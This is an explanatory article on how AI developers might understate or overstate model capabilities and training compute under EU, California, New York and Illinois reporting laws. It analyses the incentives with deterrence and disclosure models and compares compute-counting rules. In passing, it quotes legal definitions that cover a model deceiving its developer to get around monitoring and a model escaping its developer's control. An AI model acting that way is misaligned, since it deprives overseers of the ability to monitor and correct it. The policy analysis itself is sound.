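# Incentives to misreport AI capabilities under mandatory reporting laws

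## What developers must report and what counts as misreporting

Mandatory reporting laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to tell governments, and in part the public, about the risks those models carry and what has gone wrong with them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such laws since 2024. Each law relies heavily on the developer's own account, because the developer trained the model, ran the tests and kept the records. A developer can misreport by understating a model's capability, training compute or risk relative to what it knows or could readily find out, or by overstating capability beyond what the evidence supports.

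### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

The laws aim at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, and they pick these models out mainly by training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that went into training a model, and its usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at

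6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that the American states use.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but developers can roughly estimate the final figure before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces one of the AI Act's explanatory recitals, explains that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate the computing resources up front. A regulator has neither the plan nor the computing cluster's logs unless someone hands them over.

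Capability is harder to measure, even for the developer. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology. The developer picks a set of tasks, gives the model instructions and tools, grades its attempts and compares the score with a level it has decided to treat as dangerous. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's best performance. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving an intrusion task on each attempt. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the expected success rate is 10 percent. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only "10 percent" can't tell how hard the developer tried.

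Outsiders also never see early versions without safeguards, test runs that nobody wrote up, or models that the company uses only in-house. California's legislature was aware of this problem, and its law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, aiming for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

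### The four laws

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model is presumed to meet this condition once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after learning that it will, and must include the information that shows this (European Commission, *Article 52*). Article 55 also requires these providers to report serious incidents.

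When it submits its notification, the provider may argue that its model should be an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer can therefore leave the regime by showing that its model is weak, and it will have produced most of the evidence itself. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, including one that no provider has reported.

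California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets requirements for two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which states how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment results. They may include this summary in the system card, the document that developers already publish with a model to describe its evaluation results and safeguards. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

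The report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys that model to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. A large developer's published framework must still describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its in-house use of models. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

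SB 53 does not require any of the documents on its list to include a figure for training compute, so a developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 and does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that it has not. The statute also prescribes no test. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

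Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that brought it close to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template but adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

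New York's amended bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois definitions below come from the engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

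| Law | Trigger | What the developer reports | To whom | Public or confidential | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Notification within two weeks, with supporting information; serious incidents | European Commission | Article 52 does not require publication of the notification; the Commission publishes a list of the models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
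| California SB 53, in AGORA's copy; in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report with each new model; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and model reports public; internal-use summaries and incident reports confidential | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
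| New York RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate; from January 2027 | Same as California | Same documents as California; incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same split as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from the Illinois General Assembly; from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | Same documents as New York, plus an annual audit report | The public; the state's emergency management agency; the Attorney General | Same split as California; redacted audit report public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only |

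New York and Illinois also impose a small daily penalty. In New York it is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and it applies to the statement of ownership and contacts, which does not cover a model's capabilities.

The United States briefly had a federal duty of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law, complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation. No comparable federal duty appears to have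 come into force since. The three states each allow a developer to meet at least its incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one is not exempt, at least on a plain reading.

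The clause covers statements about "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A developer that inflates its model's coding ability to impress customers has probably not made a statement about catastrophic risk, though other laws may cover the exaggeration.

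SB 53's first ban also covers more companies than its fine does. The ban applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue under it. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and lies about the model's biological risks would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The New York and Illinois penalty sections have the same gap. The start-up could still be liable under other laws, because SB 53 leaves their remedies intact.

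California and New York both lowered their maximum penalties for large developers. In California, the bill's sponsors agreed to cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For the same reason, they also accepted changes that added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and moved risk assessments of in-house models out of public view. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendment cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

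The EU's maximum fine rises with a provider's annual turnover. At 3 percent, it is €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets the rule on fines, covers negligent infringements as well as intentional ones. It lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as a ground for a fine, in the same point as failing to answer the Commission's formal requests for information. The phrase may therefore apply only to answers to such requests, not to everything a provider publishes.

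### Five kinds of conduct

"Misreporting" covers several kinds of behaviour that the laws treat very differently. For example, a large developer may be about to release a model and have a set of 40 test tasks on biological weapons.

The simplest case is a false statement, such as when the system card reports that the model solved 5 of the 40 tasks but the developer's logs record 22. All three state laws forbid this, and the good-faith exception does not protect someone who has read the logs. In the EU, the developer risks a fine if it gives the Commission the false number in response to a formal request.

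A selective statement is true but leaves out relevant results. For example, the developer runs the tasks twice. The bare model solves 5, and the same model with a search tool and repeated attempts solves 22. The system card accurately reports only the first run. The word "misleading" in the state laws seems broad enough to cover this if the omission is material, but an Attorney General would first have to learn of the second run. The laws also permit some omissions. They require only summaries of results, and they allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if the developer describes the reason as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. New York's original wording, according to the National Law Review, barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions", but the amended clause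 does not mention omissions. The EU's word "incomplete" describes selective reporting better than anything in the state laws.

The laws are harder to apply when a developer avoids testing. A developer may suspect that its model would do well with a search tool, never run that test, and report that it has found no evidence of dangerous capability. That report is accurate. The state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework, so if the framework requires tests with tools, skipping them is a violation that carries a fine. But the developer writes the framework and can commit to little in it. A prosecutor could still argue that "no evidence" misleads readers when the developer has avoided the evidence, and that such a statement is not "reasonable under the circumstances". It is unclear how a court would rule on that argument. Avoiding tests appears to be the widest gap in the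 state laws, and the EU's rule on negligence narrows it only where the provider had a duty to test.

Silence means filing nothing where the law requires a report. The state laws define a critical safety incident to include a model used inside the company deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large developer that doesn't report such an incident faces a fine, even if nobody is hurt. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and no death or injury follows, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident in California or New York, so these provisions don't require the developer to report it to the state. In the EU, a provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold infringes Article 52, and the Commission can fine it.

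Threshold avoidance involves no false statement or missing report. For example, a developer plans a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26, so that the state duties never arise for that model. None of the three state laws forbids this, though they do block the crudest methods. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), the revenue test includes affiliates, and California and New York cover a developer once it starts training a model for which it *intends* to use more than the threshold amount. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model on criteria other than compute. By contrast, a developer that has passed 10^26 operations but acts as if it had not is failing to file documents it owes the state, and if it is a large developer, it can be fined for each one.

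## When a false report pays

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it knows is above a legal threshold, and can report either the true figure or a lower one. Reporting the true figure brings costly duties such as audits, extra safeguards and incident reporting. If the report is public, rivals may speed up their own work and take customers away, while investors may decide that the company is worth more. Li, Lin and Zhang (2017) point out in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* that disclosure may also lower the cost of capital because it tells shareholders more of what managers know. Reporting a lower figure avoids the duties and changes how rivals and investors react, but risks a penalty.

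### The honesty condition

Economists usually combine these amounts with a formula from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and p the probability of conviction. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and with Y otherwise, so the expected income is

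p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf.

For a false report, let G be the gain, meaning how much better off the developer is with an undiscovered lie than with the truth. Let F be the fine and p the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the false report and proves it. A developer that cares only about expected money then reports honestly when

pF > G.

Strictly, F should include everything the developer loses if the false report is discovered, such as customers, because Becker's f is the money equivalent of the whole punishment.

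In Becker's formula the offender keeps Y even after a conviction. If a court also takes back the gain, a developer that loses its case pays F + G, and the condition becomes p(F + G) > G, or

F > G(1 − p)/p.

Recovery therefore lowers the necessary fine by G, which is a larger share of the fine when detection is more likely. With a gain of $60 million, the necessary fine falls from $120 million to $60 million if the probability of detection is 50 percent, but only from $1.2 billion to $1.14 billion if it is 5 percent.

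When pF is below G, lying pays better on average than honesty, but a developer won't necessarily lie. Becker's equation for the number of offences also includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he expected more law-abiding people to commit fewer offences when the chance of conviction and the punishment were the same.

### A worked example

The dollar amounts here are invented. Crossing a threshold costs the developer $60 million in new duties. If the report is public, a high figure also helps the developer raise capital, which is worth $50 million to it, but provokes rivals, which costs it $20 million.

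In a confidential report, rivals and investors see nothing, so understatement gains the full $60 million. In a public report, the developer that understates saves $60 million in duties and avoids $20 million in damage from rivals, but it gives up $50 million in capital. Its gain is

60 + 20 − 50 = $30 million.

At a detection probability of 20 percent, the fine must exceed $60 million/0.2 = $300 million to deter the confidential lie and $30 million/0.2 = $150 million to deter the public one. If a court also recovers the gain, these fall to $240 million and $120 million. All four figures are far above the $1 million that California can charge for a violation. Publication halves the incentive to understate in this example, but only because investors reward a high figure by more than rivals punish it. If rivals punished it by more than investors rewarded it, publication would make understatement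 more attractive.

More generally, a developer's gain from understating its capabilities is the cost of the duties and the harm from rivals that it avoids, minus the value of the capital it gives up. When this sum is negative, overstating them pays instead. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| Situation (all figures in millions of dollars) | New duties from a higher figure | Effect of rivals' reaction | Value of capital raised | What pays, and by how much | Fine needed at 20% detection |
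|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 60 | none | none | Understatement, 60 | 300 |
| Public report | 60 | costs 20 | 50 | Understatement, 30 | 150 |
| Public, with keener investors | 60 | costs 20 | 120 | Overstatement, 40 | 200 |
| Public, and rivals retreat | 60 | brings in 20 | 50 | Overstatement, 10 | 50 |
| Public, and the model is already above the threshold | none | costs 20 | 50 | Overstatement, 30 | 150 |

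If investors were keener on capable models, a developer whose model is below the threshold would accept duties it doesn't owe to look more advanced.

The sign can also change depending on how rivals respond to the news. In the Stanford slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains that competitors tend to cut production when a firm's good news is only about that firm, such as progress on its own technology, and to expand when the news is about demand for a product they all sell.

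The last row seems the most relevant to the largest developers. They are already above the threshold and owe the duties, so further exaggeration adds nothing to their compliance costs. The table assumes that this extra exaggeration influences rivals and investors as much as crossing the threshold did, which may overstate its effect. Any fine for inflating a capability such as coding would probably have to come from outside the state AI laws.

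### Raising the fine or the chance of detection

A developer that cares only about expected money responds the same way to a $300 million fine with a 20 percent chance of detection as to a $100 million fine with a 60 percent chance. Otherwise, its response also depends on its attitude to risk. According to Becker, a risk-averse offender responds more to a larger punishment, and an offender who likes risk responds more to a higher probability of conviction. He cited studies of seven types of American felony in which the probability usually had the greater effect, but that finding is hard to apply to company boards.

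Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise p close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain. In the confidential example, a fine slightly above $60 million would be enough. But detection takes investigators and courts, while a fine only transfers money, so a government that wants to save money will be tempted to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Companies also can't pay more than they have. At 5 percent detection, deterring the lie in the confidential example would take a fine above $1.2 billion, which would bankrupt a small developer before it had paid in full.

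The chance of detection also depends on how the developer misleads. An omitted test run is harder to find and prove than a false score. If prosecutors can prove a false score half the time and an omission one time in twenty, then for the same $60 million gain, the fine must exceed $120 million to deter the false score and $1.2 billion to deter the omission. Becker also pointed to evidence that offenders substitute one offence for another. Raising the fine for false numbers alone could therefore push developers towards leaving test runs out of their reports, or towards not running the tests at all.

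### Why silence should give a developer away

Omission can be a poor strategy, because readers may notice the gap and assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague and so discloses the exact number.

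The same reasoning applies to a test score. Suppose every developer runs the same test of how well its model resists misuse in biology. Scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. If only developers with 90 or more publish, the rest average 45, so readers will assume that any developer who doesn't publish scored 45. Every developer between 45 and 90 then does better to publish. Once they do, the average among those still silent is 22.5, and developers above that figure publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a score of zero is left to hide.

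Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misstate it. The buyer treats anything missing as unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Readers of a system card that summarises 10 out of 30 tests are in much the same position, provided they know that there were 30.

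If unravelling worked, a duty to disclose would add little to a ban on lies. Grossman studied what such a duty adds, but he assumed that the seller could prove a statement at no cost. A developer cannot prove "Our model is safe" that way. "The model solved 5 of 40 tasks with a search tool and ten attempts per task" is easier to prove, though outsiders would still need access to the model or the logs. Milgrom acknowledged that in his basic model the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

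### When disclosure costs something

Unravelling stops early if publication is expensive. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, a firm pays a fixed cost c to disclose. As Smith sets it out, the firm discloses only above a cut-off T, which solves

T − c = the average of all values below T.

Because the scores above are evenly spread, the average score below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent and readers treat silence as a score of 10. If it costs the equivalent of 50 points or more, nobody discloses and readers learn nothing from silence.

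For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure could be staff time, an outside check or revealing methods that rivals can copy. In biology and cybersecurity, a detailed result may also help an attacker. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two results from Verrecchia's work: a higher fixed cost raises the cut-off for disclosure, and more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. Withholding the result of a standard test with fixed tools and a fixed number of attempts should therefore harm a developer more than withholding the result of a loosely defined test.

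### When nobody knows whether the developer ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith teaches, a manager may have no information, and an uninformed manager can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for an uninformed one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches the same conclusion for persuasion in general, that unravelling fails once listeners are unsure what the speaker knows.

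Suppose that 25 out of 100 developers have not run the biology test, and that readers can't tell which. The other 75 have run it, with scores spread evenly as before. The cut-off settles at 33:

- The 25 untested developers are silent, and their models would average 50.
- Another 25 developers, a third of those that ran the test, scored below 33. They are silent too, and they average about 17.
- Readers therefore assume about 33 of anyone who is silent.

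Staying silent makes a developer with a score of 30 look better than publishing would, but makes one with a score of 40 look worse. Half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, but readers can't tell which ones. Even a few untested developers provide some cover for those with bad scores. If only 1 developer in 100 had skipped the test, the cut-off for publishing would still be about 9, and roughly nine developers with bad scores would stay silent along with the untested one.

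Smith suggests that Dye's model fits cases such as clinical trials, where results arrive at times that outsiders don't know. Capability evaluations look similar, because developers run many of them in private. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news must also consider what may turn up later. A developer with a poor first score therefore has another reason to hold it back, because further work on safeguards may lead to a better one.

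These models probably predict more silence than actually occurs. Smith cites research on company forecasts that found voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often managers release bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if they delay. Both reasons could apply to a developer that expects to publish many more system cards.

In Smith's version of the model the chance of being uninformed is fixed, but an AI developer can choose not to run a test. If the test cost nothing and the developer could hide results freely, it could only gain from testing, since it could publish a good score and hide a bad one. Under a ban on misleading statements, testing can leave it worse off. Suppose a bad result would oblige the developer to spend $60 million on safeguards, and it puts the chance of a bad result at 40 percent. An honest developer that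 runs the test expects to pay $24 million, plus the cost of the test itself. One that runs it and hides a bad score risks a fine. One that never runs it has no result to hide and, unless the law or its own framework requires the test, may owe nothing. It loses some credibility, but readers still assume a score of 33 instead of 0. A heavier fine for concealing results, without a duty to test, could therefore leave more models untested.

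In Dye's later work on firms with a legal duty to disclose, a firm's disclosure depends on how often it receives information, the damages, and the chance of detection. Dye also finds, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has the information. A public list of the tests AI developers ran would have a similar effect, even without the scores, because a developer on the list could no longer pretend it had not been tested.

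## Keeping training compute below reporting thresholds

The condition pF > G does not apply to threshold avoidance, because training a model below the threshold is not an offence. A developer considering a slightly smaller model weighs the duties it would avoid against the capability it would give up. That trade-off depends partly on how the law counts compute.

### The incentive at the threshold

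Duties tied to a compute threshold begin all at once, a jump that economists call a notch. Under the three state laws, a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations triggers no duties, while one trained with 1.01 × 10^26 triggers all of them.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and considers cutting it to 0.99 × 10^26, a reduction of 17.5 percent. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss would remain however long training went on, and researchers call the rest reducible loss. If reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a stylised figure, the cut multiplies it by

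(0.99/1.2)^−0.05 ≈ 1.01,

an increase of about 1 percent. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use 0.15 in one of their calculations, and at that value the same cut raises reducible loss by about 3 percent. Users might not notice either change, although loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

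The cut costs the developer less than it appears to. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations. Suppose that the model's commercial value falls linearly as reducible loss rises, and that the developer chose 1.2 × 10^26 operations because at that size the last dollar of compute added just one dollar of value. The cut then saves $21 million in compute but loses about $23 million in value, so the developer gives up roughly $2 million to avoid duties that cost $60 million in the invented example used earlier.

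On the same assumptions, any developer planning a run of up to about 2.2 × 10^26 would do better to stop just below the threshold. A developer planning 10^27 would lose about $1.55 billion by doing so, so it would accept the duties instead. Companies just behind the frontier should therefore be more tempted to avoid the threshold than the leaders are.

A developer that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations also gains less by keeping its next model below that threshold. In California it remains a frontier developer because of the earlier model, and if it is large, it still needs a published framework for that model. A smaller next model avoids only the duties that would attach to that model, such as the report on its release.

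### What goes into the count

The same training run can come to 0.99 × 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, depending on which operations the developer counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this question in an annex, while SB 53 has one sentence on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a standard that isn't tied to any particular law. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their proposals for the AI Act and the former federal order.

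| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, from the European Commission | SB 53, in AGORA's copy | Proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos | Proposal by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts when the provider does it | Counts, as does reinforcement learning | Count it only above 15% of the original training compute | Count it, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
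| Reusing an earlier model's weights | Counts the earlier model's training | Counts the original run and later material modifications | Lower the threshold for models built by enlarging a smaller one | Count it, unless the earlier model was openly available for free |
| Learning from a larger model | Leaves out the larger model's training | Not mentioned | Cover the smaller model if the larger one is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Count the larger model's training |
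| Synthetic data | Counts generation, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | No separate rule | Count it |
| Answering users | Not listed, and apparently outside the count | Not mentioned | Count what exceeds the usual amount | Leave it out |

Fine-tuning is the most settled issue. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model below the federal threshold and then add a large second round of training that nobody counted. SB 53 prevents this by adding the compute used in later training to the original total. Illinois enacted the same rule, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Casper and colleagues would exclude training done only to reduce risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. They acknowledge that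 developers may pass off ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor can check.

Developers can also save compute by reusing a trained model. They can enlarge it by adding new parameters, and the result learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. Counting the compute from both stages of training doesn't solve the problem, because the total is still lower for the same capability. They therefore suggest an American threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for such models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

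The rules differ most on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it in-house. It spends 1 × 10^25 operations having that model write training text, then spends 4 × 10^25 training a smaller model on the text, and releases the smaller model. The released model's count would be:

- 4 × 10^25 under SB 53, if a court took the statute's silence to exclude both the large model and the text it wrote.
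- 5 × 10^25 under the EU guidelines, which add the writing of the text but not the training of the large model.
- 3.5 × 10^26 under the standard that Casper and colleagues propose.

On this reading, the released model is below California's threshold, though it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 in any case. If the developer counts as large under California's law, its framework would still have to cover in-house use of the large model, but the developer would not have to publish a report on the released model, which is the one people use. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover the released model because the large model is above the threshold.

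The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from larger frontier models when the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Alston & Bird. The amendment appears to have removed that clause, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) defines a frontier model under the amended act only by the threshold of 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues had read the European Commission's draft guidelines as counting the larger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total, but the final version expressly excludes it.

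The EU guidelines are stricter about synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data are exempt because a provider may be unable to tell them from other public material. Casper and colleagues favour a similar exemption for open resources, but suggest withholding it from anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a partly trained model, resume training it and count only the compute used after publication.

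Whether to count the compute used to answer users' requests is a harder question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) explicitly excluded methods that improve a model while it is in use. The final guidelines omit that sentence but still define the count by activities "prior to deployment". Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count the extra compute, though they admit that the method may be too expensive to be a useful way around the law, because the developer pays for that compute with every answer. A regulator would also have to decide which customer's usage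 to measure, since the same model can use very different amounts of compute on different requests.

Even with agreed rules, the count is an estimate. The consultation draft presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5 percent. The final guidelines accept any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. This margin is wider than the 17.5 percent cut in the example above, so a developer near the threshold might not need to shrink its model if it could defend a low estimate. Providers must document their assumptions, but a provider that concludes it is below the threshold doesn't have to send them to the Commission unless asked. Casper and colleagues would instead require itemised reports, with a description, a calculation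 and a justification for each activity.

Dividing a training run among several sites doesn't change the legal total, because these laws count operations per model and not per location.

### The one-third rule and the 15 percent proposal

The EU guidelines and Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal both measure fine-tuning against the original model's compute, but for different purposes. The EU's one-third rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. It doesn't exempt the original provider, which must count all of its own fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent rule would determine whether fine-tuning counts toward a model's training compute.

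A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might receive another 1.2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, about 13 percent of the original compute. If the same developer does both, the total under SB 53 is 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. Under the 15 percent rule, the fine-tuning wouldn't count and the total would stay at 9 × 10^25. If a different company does the fine-tuning, it has no provider duties under the EU rule until it uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original compute. If that company can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

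SB 53 sets no percentage threshold for companies that modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so on a plain reading it does not cover a company that lightly modifies another company's frontier model.

Pistillo and Villalobos set their floor at 15 percent, rounding up from published training experiments in which 14.4 percent more compute lowered loss by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement they could distinguish from noise. Their main reason for having a floor is practical, since most fine-tuning uses under 1 percent of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The Commission reasoned that a modification using more than one third of the original compute changes a model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't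 have foreseen.

Neither percentage is a reliable measure of danger. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. For large developers, SB 53's rule of counting all compute seems better than a 15 percent allowance, which would let a model's total rise from 9 × 10^25 operations to 1.035 × 10^26 without triggering the reporting threshold.

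### Whether developers have done it

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and there is hardly enough data for one. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26, and noted that many models have no public compute estimate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful now exceed 10^26 and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range around the threshold, only one or two would fall between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^26. Finding three or four there would be weak evidence of bunching, especially since the errors in outside estimates are probably larger than the width of that band.

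A provider that notifies the Commission must report its compute to two significant figures, but a provider below the threshold only has to monitor its own total. Regulators therefore receive figures from developers that crossed the threshold and need other sources for those that stayed below it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind major models, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it. Although this could look like an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold, Epoch gave a technical explanation. OpenAI had found that further training of a smaller model, much of it reinforcement learning for reasoning, brought faster gains than another very large initial run. Epoch expected compute to rise again once OpenAI had scaled up the new method.

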